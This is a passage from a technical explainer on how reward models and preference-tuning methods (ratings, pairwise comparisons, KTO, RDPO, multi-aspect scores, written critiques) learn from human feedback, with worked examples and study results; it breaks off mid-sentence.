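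A has the higher raw rating, although the lenient annotator rated A below their own average and the strict annotator rated B above theirs. Normalizing the ratings, by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by their standard deviation, puts B ahead. If both annotators had rated both responses, the difference in leniency would have cancelled out, but the strict annotator would still have had twice the influence on the average rating because their ratings are twice as spread out.

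As with stated payments, normalizing can erase real differences unless annotators receive their material at random. It also assumes that one person's scale is a shifted and stretched copy of another's. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives an example with scores from 0 to 1, in which one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A straight line through those two points would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is above the maximum of 1. The paper also quotes John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 ICML machine learning conference, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

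Annotators can use the same rating scale very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 5-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. When annotators compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were closer to the consensus.

Many researchers conclude that only the order of a person's ratings is usable, but Wang and Shah proved that ratings contain more information than that. In their simplest case, two reviewers with unknown scales each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks anything, so order alone allows only a guess. Their method picks the item with the higher score, but with a probability that rises with the gap $g$ between the scores, for example

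$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse item 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the gap is 0.8 and the method is right 72% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, that item scores higher, but the gap is only 0.4 and the method is still right 36% of the time. The average is 54%, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. The method beats 50% for any pair of scales, but the margin can be tiny.

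### Unequal steps

Even a single annotator's 5-point scale is not necessarily cardinal. The numbers label ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Suppose an annotator gives 1 to dangerous answers, 3 to adequate ones and 5 to excellent ones, and a developer values these at −10, 1 and 3. A model with ratings of 1, 5 and 5 then has a higher average rating than a model with three 3s (3.7 versus 3) but a lower average value to the developer (−1.3 versus 1). Normalizing the ratings would not help, because it rescales every step by the same factor. A developer could instead learn where each category begins, as ordinal regression does for graded comparisons.

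The scale also has a top. An annotator who has given one response a 5 has no way to show that the next is better. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, note that ties are common in ratings and that a finer scale may add noise instead of precision. They combine ratings with rankings in one statistical model. Each item has a quality $p$ between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), which determines its average rating, and the chance of ranking A above B is

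$$\sigma(\theta(p_B - p_A))$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly people agree. If $\theta$ is 10 and the qualities differ by 0.1, people rank the better item first 73% of the time. The rankings help to separate items with equal ratings, and the ratings fix the level that rankings leave open. However, the model assumes equally spaced ratings.

### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether rating responses singly and comparing them in pairs lead to the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and made 46,500 comparisons. For a subset of 500 pairs, 13 people rated the 1,000 responses one at a time, and 13 other people compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each response or pair.

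The team then inferred a preference from each pair of ratings and checked it against the direct choice, combining three people's answers in each format:

| Inferred preference and direct choice | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format but not the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore disagreed about 59% of the time for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. Most disagreements involved a tie in one format, and reversals were much rarer. Still, agreement was low (about 41% for people and 42% for GPT-3.5). If the ratings and choices had been unrelated, with the same numbers of ties and wins, they would have matched 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

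The format may not account for all of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, people's ratings and choices agreed about 63% of the time, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching annotators. But the comparison between formats combined three people's answers on each side, which should have reduced the noise, so the format may still have had some effect.

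In a further test, annotators rated both responses in a pair together. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference from separate ratings. This suggests that annotators' preferences depend on whether they see the alternative, and not only on whether they give a score or make a choice. The team did not report how often preferences from two sets of separate ratings would agree, which would have shown how much of the 58% was noise.

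The format also affected which model looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to 553 new instructions. People judged the results against those of an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
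|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. The evidence for this is weak when people rated responses, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that training on choices looked clearly better when people chose between responses, but no better when they rated them.

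### Judging options alone or together

Psychologists have found similar reversals with consumer goods. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from people who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
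| Average offer from people who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can judge the number of entries by comparison.

In a 1998 experiment, Hsee used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

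An annotator who reads a single response may not notice a wrong drug dose, but a second response with a different dose could prompt them to check. A clumsy tone is obvious with or without a comparison. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found a related problem when annotators marked errors in translations. If they worked on each translation separately, they were inconsistent about errors that two translations shared, so equally good translations could receive different scores. Marking the translations side by side made the annotations more consistent.

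The annotators' explanations in *Peering Through Preferences* leave unclear which qualities matter more in ratings and which matter more in comparisons. According to the abstract, people rated dense responses higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing. In an example in the main text, however, people comparing two responses preferred the dense one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense.

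Separate ratings are sometimes a better guide than side-by-side comparisons. Most users read only one answer, so a difference that is noticeable only next to an alternative may not affect them. This is a reason to trust separate ratings of tone or length, which users can judge for themselves, but a poor reason to trust them on medical accuracy, where an error harms users whether or not they notice it.

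### Regression and good/bad labels

The simplest way to train on ratings is regression. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and trained a reward model $f$ with the loss

$$\big(\sigma(f(x, y)) - a\big)^2$$

With enough data, the prediction from least-squares regression approaches the average rating of similar responses, which would equal average utility if ratings measured utility. In practice, the average also depends on who did the rating. Regression can still work well. On HelpSteer2, it roughly matched the best training on comparisons alone.

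Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, reduce the rating to a single label, good or bad, and train the language model directly. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less. In KTO the outcome is $r$, the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become since the start of training. With the default weights, the losses are

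$$\text{good: } 1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z)), \qquad \text{bad: } 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))$$

The reference point $z$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own responses, which is the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. If training makes a good response more probable only through a crude change that also moves the model far from its starting point, $z$ rises too and the loss hardly falls. Sampling new responses to compute $z$ would be slow, so KTO estimates $z$ by pairing prompts in a training batch with responses to other prompts.

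The table compares KTO's loss for a good response with a logistic loss like DPO's. "Push" means the slope of the loss.

| $\beta(r - z)$ | KTO: loss (push) | Logistic: loss (push) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 (0.01) | 5.01 (0.99) |
| −2 | 0.88 (0.10) | 2.13 (0.88) |
| 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.69 (0.50) |
| 2 | 0.12 (0.10) | 0.13 (0.12) |

If training has made a response labeled good much less probable, the label may be wrong. KTO almost ignores such a label, while the logistic loss gives it the most weight. But KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons and KTO to do better on noisy ones.

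In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It solved 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. KTO also worked with unbalanced data: a Llama model trained with it still beat its DPO counterpart when 90% of the good responses were discarded and the rest were given more weight.

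The team derived these labels from comparisons rather than from people rating single responses. They labelled each chosen response good and each rejected one bad, even if both were excellent. The experiments therefore show that the loss works, but they don't show that users' thumbs up and down are reliable. A good/bad label still depends on the user's personal scale, so a strict user may reject an answer that a lenient one would approve. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO but avoids this problem because its feedback comes from running the code.

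### Adding rating gaps to DPO

Viano and colleagues keep the comparisons and add the difference between the two responses' ratings, $g$. Let $d$ be the score gap implied by the language model, as before. Their two main methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, use the losses

$$\text{RDPO: } -\log \sigma\left(d - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right), \qquad \text{ML-RDPO: } -\log \sigma(d) + \frac{(g - d)^2}{2V}$$

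RDPO is a margin loss, like the one for graded comparisons, with the rating gap as the margin. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. ML-RDPO adds the DPO loss to a squared error like the one in Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO. Its parameter $V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the rating gaps.

Known error bounds for learning from a fixed set of comparisons grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, because nearly everyone makes the same choice when a preference is strong. With accurate ratings, the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially. The bound for RDPO depends on the smaller of DPO's error and the ratings' error, so bad ratings should do no harm. But this guarantee requires setting $\beta_1$ to reflect the accuracy of the ratings, which a developer rarely knows.

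The team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings, and tested each on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and the second or third highest in the others. ML-RDPO had the highest in two. Both usually beat methods that used only choices or only ratings.

The comparison with ratings alone is hard to interpret. The team set $V$ to 0.01, and at that value the ML-RDPO loss for a single pair is lowest when $d$ is within 0.01 of the rating gap, so the choice between the two responses hardly matters. The ratings-only method minimizes the same squared error, but the team trained it with a learning rate ten times lower, and some of the difference in results may come from such settings.

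To test robustness, the team swapped the two responses' ratings in 10% or 30% of pairs. When $\beta_1$ was 1/40, which makes the margin four times the rating gap, performance dropped quickly. When $\beta_1$ was 1/10, which makes the margin equal to the gap, the swaps had almost no effect. Adding random noise to the ratings gave similar results. ML-RDPO also did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

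These errors were random, and all the ratings came from one model. Human annotators would also differ consistently in how they use the scale. Using the gap between two responses' ratings would correct for some annotators rating everything higher than others do, provided the same person rated both responses, but not for some spreading their ratings more widely. It would also discard information about how good the two responses are, because a pair rated 1 and 2 has the same gap as a pair rated 4 and 5.

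### A probability for each level

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability for each score from 1 to 9. It reads these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as its next word. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t)$$

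Suppose there are only three levels, numbered 1 to 3, and A has probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% from lowest to highest, while B has 30%, 50% and 20%. A then beats B 57% of the time, loses 13% and ties 30%. Averaging the levels gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 1.9.

Training needs only comparisons, but it then pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, however good they are. To fix the level, the team added labels of good, normal and bad, and trained the model to put most of the probability on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 accordingly. The effects on a 32-billion-parameter model were mixed:

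| Measure | Comparisons only | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| RMB | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| PPE Preference | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| PPE Correctness | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 10.6% | 5.2% |

The first four rows measure how well the model picks the better response. The last row measures the gap between its confidence and its accuracy when it sorts responses into the three quality levels. The labels roughly halved this gap but did little to help the model pick the better response, as one would expect if comparisons already determine which response is better but not the quality level of each.

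The team blames the losses on noisy labels. An AI had assigned most of them, with light manual correction. When annotators labelled 31,000 role-play examples more carefully, accuracy on pairs rose from 71.3% to 72.1%. The model could also learn from a mix of labelled and unlabelled comparisons, so a developer does not have to label every response.

### When ratings help

Whether to collect ratings or comparisons depends largely on how noisy each is. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave online workers seven tasks, such as estimating distances between cities. Some workers gave numbers and others compared pairs. In every task, the orderings implied by the numbers contained more errors than the direct comparisons. For distances, the error rate was 46% with numbers and 17% with comparisons. The gap was smallest for rating advertising taglines,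 the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. Workers contradicted one another on taglines 31% of the time with numbers and 29% with comparisons.

A rating carries more information than a choice between two responses, so it can be noisier and still be worth collecting. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the better format depends on the noise in each and the range of quality among the items, not on the number of items or judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if many responses are about equally good, one rating is as informative as one comparison when the rating's random error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. When two responses differ in quality by that much, the better one is preferred 80% of the time. If reading takes most of the annotator's time, ratings and comparisons are equally informative at a standard deviation of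 about 2 points, because an annotator can rate two responses in the time it takes to compare one pair.

This calculation covers only random error. An annotator's leniency does not average out, however many responses they rate, so careful data collection can matter more than the format. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people rated translations on a 5-point scale or compared them in pairs. Agreement, measured from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairwise choices. Normalizing the ratings raised their agreement to 0.28, and then removing raters who contradicted themselves raised it to 0.51. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that agreement on choices reached at most 0.39, after the researchers removed translations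 with highly variable judgements. The final figures show that ratings can become much more reliable, but not that they are better than choices, because the researchers cleaned the two datasets differently.

Ratings are most useful when a developer needs to know whether a response is acceptable at all, or when users see only one answer. They work best if each annotator rates many randomly assigned responses, some of which others also rate, and if the dataset records who gave each rating. If many anonymous people each rate only one of two responses to a prompt, much of the difference between the ratings may reflect the people and not the responses. A developer who only needs to know which response is better can avoid this problem by having one person compare both.

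## Several qualities in one choice, and how to score them separately

A rating of 4 and a choice of A over B have the same limitation: each combines everything the annotator noticed into one judgement. Suppose an annotator's value for a response is a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy, clarity, length and safety:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k(x, y)$$

Here $a_k$ is how much of quality $k$ the response has, and $w_k$ is how much the annotator cares about it. A weight can be negative, as the weight on length is for someone who dislikes long answers. If the annotator makes no mistakes, choosing A over B shows only that

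$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(a_k(A) - a_k(B)\big) > 0$$

That is one inequality for four unknown weights, and some choices don't narrow the weights down at all. If A is better than B on every quality, anyone with positive weights will choose A.

Two annotators can also choose the same response for opposite reasons. Say A is one point more accurate than B and one point longer:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Value of A minus value of B |
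|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The first annotator chooses A despite its length, while the second chooses it mostly because of its length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both choose A 88% of the time, so repeating the question would not reveal their different reasons. A reward model trained only on pairs like this one could learn to reward accuracy, length or any mixture of the two, and would fit the data equally well in each case.

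### Recovering the weights from many comparisons

But developers train on thousands of different pairs, which can distinguish the two annotators. Suppose both also compare C with D, where C is one point more accurate and one point shorter. The first annotator values C 4 points more than D and chooses it 98% of the time. The second values C 1 point less and chooses it 27% of the time. The first annotator's weights must therefore add up to 2 and differ by 4, so they are 3 and −1. With more qualities, logistic regression can estimate the weights, provided the pairs differ in at least as many independent ways as there are weights.

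Ordinary preference data may not vary enough to separate the weight people give to length from the weight they give to accuracy. If the longer response is always more accurate by the same amount, only the sum of the two weights can be estimated. If the differences in length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, estimating either weight takes roughly five times as many comparisons as it would with no correlation. At 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many.

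The annotators must also share the same weights, or the dataset must record who made each choice. Pooling equal numbers of choices from the two annotators above would give weights of about 1.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for length. Their true average weights are 1.75 and 0.25, so the pooled estimate greatly overstates how much they value length.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied regression to seven public datasets without choosing the qualities in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair by a few features on which its responses differ. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words. The features predicted choices with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a reward model scored 0.77. A few readable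 features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The features also show what each dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content. They came from one model, prompted to write four answers with diverse values. If both responses in every pair take the same position on some value, adding more annotators won't show how much people care about it.

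A weight that is accurate for one dataset can also be misleading elsewhere. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize the topic in prompts where it is relevant.

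A larger gap in the regression concerns accuracy. The team removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the text representations they used probably do not encode whether an answer is correct. Regression can only weigh qualities that somebody has measured, and accuracy is one of the hardest to measure. The team also notes that the weights are correlations, so changing a feature would not necessarily change people's choices.

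### Length, style and confident wording

Length is easy to measure, and it predicts choices well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here the $\beta$s are the two chatbots' scores, $z$ lists differences in style between their answers and $\gamma$ gives the weight on each. For length, the difference is

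$$\frac{\text{length}(A) - \text{length}(B)}{\text{length}(A) + \text{length}(B)}$$

rescaled so that the weights on different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

The weight on length was 0.249, so one extra unit on the rescaled measure raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. When the team left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists then included part of the effect of length.

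When LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place on the leaderboard to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the adjusted ranking is not a pure measure of substance, because length and quality may be correlated. For example, an answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may also be better, and controlling for length removes credit for both.

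Later data also show a preference for longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people compared answers during their ordinary conversations with chatbots. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Answers that took longer to load also did better. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with more careful thought, though an unmeasured difference in quality could produce the same pattern.

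Tone is harder to separate from an answer's other qualities. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena, the organization that took over Chatbot Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the regression included length and formatting, no tone had a weight larger than 0.05 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. Very positive answers probably owed much of their advantage to other differences between the chatbots.

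An experiment that deliberately changes one quality gives stronger evidence than a regression on votes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated answers and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which errors an answer contained. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately assertive.

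The unseen weights voters give to different qualities can also affect safety. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning alternative was often unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would get 25%. After the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the benchmark's other tests.

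### Reasons for 18,000 Arena choices

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to infer the reasons behind individual votes. They began with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single question and answer, and did not end in a tie. They gave GPT-4o both answers, told it which one the voter had preferred and asked for the likely reasons. After merging similar reasons and dropping rare ones, they had 21 categories, which covered more than 89% of the 4,469 distinct reasons GPT-4o had given. The seven most common were:

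| Inferred reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |
| Innovation | 5.2% |

Most choices had two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Thoroughness and conciseness are both common reasons, but thoroughness favors longer responses and conciseness favors shorter ones, so an average weight on length would hide both effects.

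These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses, and its instructions asked for "stylistic" reasons, which may have reduced the share about accuracy. To check them, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to pick plausible reasons for other people's choices from six options. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. But they also knew which answer had won, and some of the alternatives came from unrelated conversations. GPT-4o's reasons are therefore plausible, but the voters may not have had them in mind.

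Community Alignment has better evidence of this kind because some of its annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method found in the same pairs. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

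The inferred reasons are useful even if some are wrong. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked chatbots using only the choices attributed to conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the overall winner, came third. Training with DPO on those choices alone made a model's responses 60% shorter. But the same approach produced a significant improvement in fewer than half of the categories.

### A separate score for each quality

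Developers can ask annotators to score each quality separately, so that they don't have to guess the reasons for a choice. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, calls these scores multi-aspect ratings and lists HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback as examples. NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, contains about 37,000 responses that annotators rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 uses the same five qualities for about 21,000 responses, two per prompt. UltraFeedback is larger, but its ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

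A reward model can learn all these scores together. Its final layer outputs one number $r_k$ for each quality instead of a single score, and training compares each output with the annotator's rating $s_k$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_k \big(r_k(x, y) - s_k\big)^2, \qquad \text{reward} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

The developer sets the weights after training, so if the language model starts to ramble, the developer can make the weight on verbosity more negative without collecting new labels. Unlike a single number, the separate outputs also show why a response scored badly.

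The extra ratings do not necessarily make the reward model better at predicting which response people prefer. The 2026 survey measured how much each kind of feedback in HelpSteer3 helps to recover annotators' combined preference. Plain choices already contained most of the information, and scores and written comments added only a little, which is not surprising because the target was itself an overall preference. The survey concludes that richer feedback matters more for specific goals, such as finding where an answer goes wrong.

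In a newer design, developers look for the qualities inside the reward model, so annotators don't have to rate each one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose score comes from many learned features, each counting for or against a response. GPT-4o read examples that activated each feature and described what they had in common. One feature responded to structured, analytical text about calculations or programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Developers can inspect such features, but the features' weights still come from overall preferences, so any confusion of length with accuracy in annotators' choices will carry over to the weights.

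### Marks on particular passages

A score for accuracy still doesn't show which sentence was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in the text of answers to questions. Each question came with passages that contained the necessary facts. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts. They also noted whether the answer as a whole left out important information.

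Each kind of error had its own reward model. One scored each sub-sentence for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. The first two gave +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The team trained the completeness model on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the pairs differed on a single known quality.

During reinforcement learning, the language model received each reward at the end of the passage it applied to, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A sentence with one relevant sub-sentence and correct facts earned 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A relevant but false one earned 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With ordinary RLHF, the model would receive one number at the end of the answer, and training would need many samples to identify which sentence had lowered it.

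Wu and colleagues found that marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators agreed more about each kind of error than about overall preferences. Separate reward models for relevance, facts and completeness were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, compared with 57% for one trained on overall preferences. This comparison is only rough because the models were tested on different tasks.

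The team then trained a language model with each method and had people judge the results on 200 questions. The fine-grained version made fewer of both kinds of error that annotators had marked than the version trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. People preferred it overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other version on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be chance.

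More recent work applies the same idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The 2026 survey describes feedback on individual tool calls and rewards for intermediate goals. A program can often check these steps using the results of running them, so they may not need an annotator.

### Choosing the qualities and the weights

Separate scores move the problem of weights from the annotator to the developer. Wu and colleagues showed how much depends on the decision by changing only the weight on relevance. Their own reward models scored the answers:

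| Weight on relevance | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

No row is best on every measure. A lower weight on relevance let the model copy more from the source passages, which made its answers longer, more factual and less direct. When the team removed the relevance reward, the average length on a separate set of questions rose from 102 to 179. Rewards add up over an answer, so each extra correct sentence increases the total, and the method rewards length even though length has no weight of its own.

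Asking about qualities separately also does not guarantee independent ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that assertive wording makes annotators overlook errors. If so, it will raise the accuracy rating as well as the overall one, and a developer who puts more weight on accuracy will also be rewarding assertive wording.

Even perfect ratings can defeat a weighted sum. Suppose annotators score three responses for accuracy and warmth:

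| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Equal weights | Accuracy counts triple | Warmth counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Response A suits a question about a drug dose, and B suits a request for a condolence note, so no single set of weights works for both. Someone who rejects any response that scores 1 on either quality would choose C, but no set of positive weights ranks C first. To select C, a developer would need a different rule, such as a minimum score for each quality.

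People's preferences change with the task. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, humour and engagement explained almost no choices about computer science but mattered more in the arts and humanities. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a weight on length of 0.141, compared with 0.33 for Search Arena, a site for chatbots that search the web. Chatbot Arena's operators noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in search and stopped controlling for it by default on their search leaderboard, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

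People's treatment of citations varies even more. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as citations that supported its claims, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. SciArena's voters clearly preferred citations that matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations in total but more varied ones. That analysis estimated the effect of variety separately, so the preference for fewer citations may come partly from which qualities the analysis included rather than from the judges.

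One remedy is to let the weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts 19 separate scores, and a small second network weights them based on the prompt. (Written criteria tailored to each prompt serve the same purpose.) But the second network learns its weights from pairwise choices. To set them correctly for medical questions, it needs medical pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately, and it needs similar pairs for every other kind of prompt.

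## Critiques, corrections and written criteria

Annotators can also explain in words what matters for a particular prompt. A comment such as "the dose in the second paragraph is ten times too high" identifies the fault, its location and how to fix it. But reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward and DPO needs a preference pair, so developers have to convert the comment into a form the training algorithm can use.

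### From a comment to a training signal

In the simplest method, a person or a model rewrites the response to meet the criticism, and the developer trains the language model to imitate the revision $y'$ with the loss $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. This loss covers every word of the revision, so if a 200-word answer differs from the original only in the dose, nearly all the training is on words that needed no correction.

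A correction also produces a pair, with the edited response as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. Suppose both begin with the same text $u$, after which the edited response continues with $v'$ and the original with $v$. The score gap in DPO is then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(v' \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v' \mid x, u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v \mid x, u)}$$

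If an edit changes the dose at word 150, the first 149 words are the same in both versions and cancel out of the loss. Later words can still affect the loss even if nobody changed them, because their probabilities depend on the dose. The edit is also the only possible reason for preferring one version, unlike in a choice between two separately written answers.

Developers can also use comments to build a reward, either by training a reward model to write its own critiques or by turning criticisms into criteria that a judge can check in new responses. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* found that written comments help explain why annotators give high or low scores and why they disagree.

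### Feedback and edits in HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both comments and corrections. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words about a response. Unless most of them found the response perfect or useless, other annotators then edited it to address the three comments that agreed most about its helpfulness. The final data contain comments on about 82,000 responses and edits of about 14,000.

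Wang and colleagues trained one copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to write comments and another to apply them. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. They suspect that it learned to copy because human edits leave most of the early words unchanged. To fix this, they used reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward model, so even this method of learning from written feedback depended on pairwise comparisons. They trained the reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged responses and to edits that ignored the comments.

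They used the two models to revise answers from another NVIDIA chatbot, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct:

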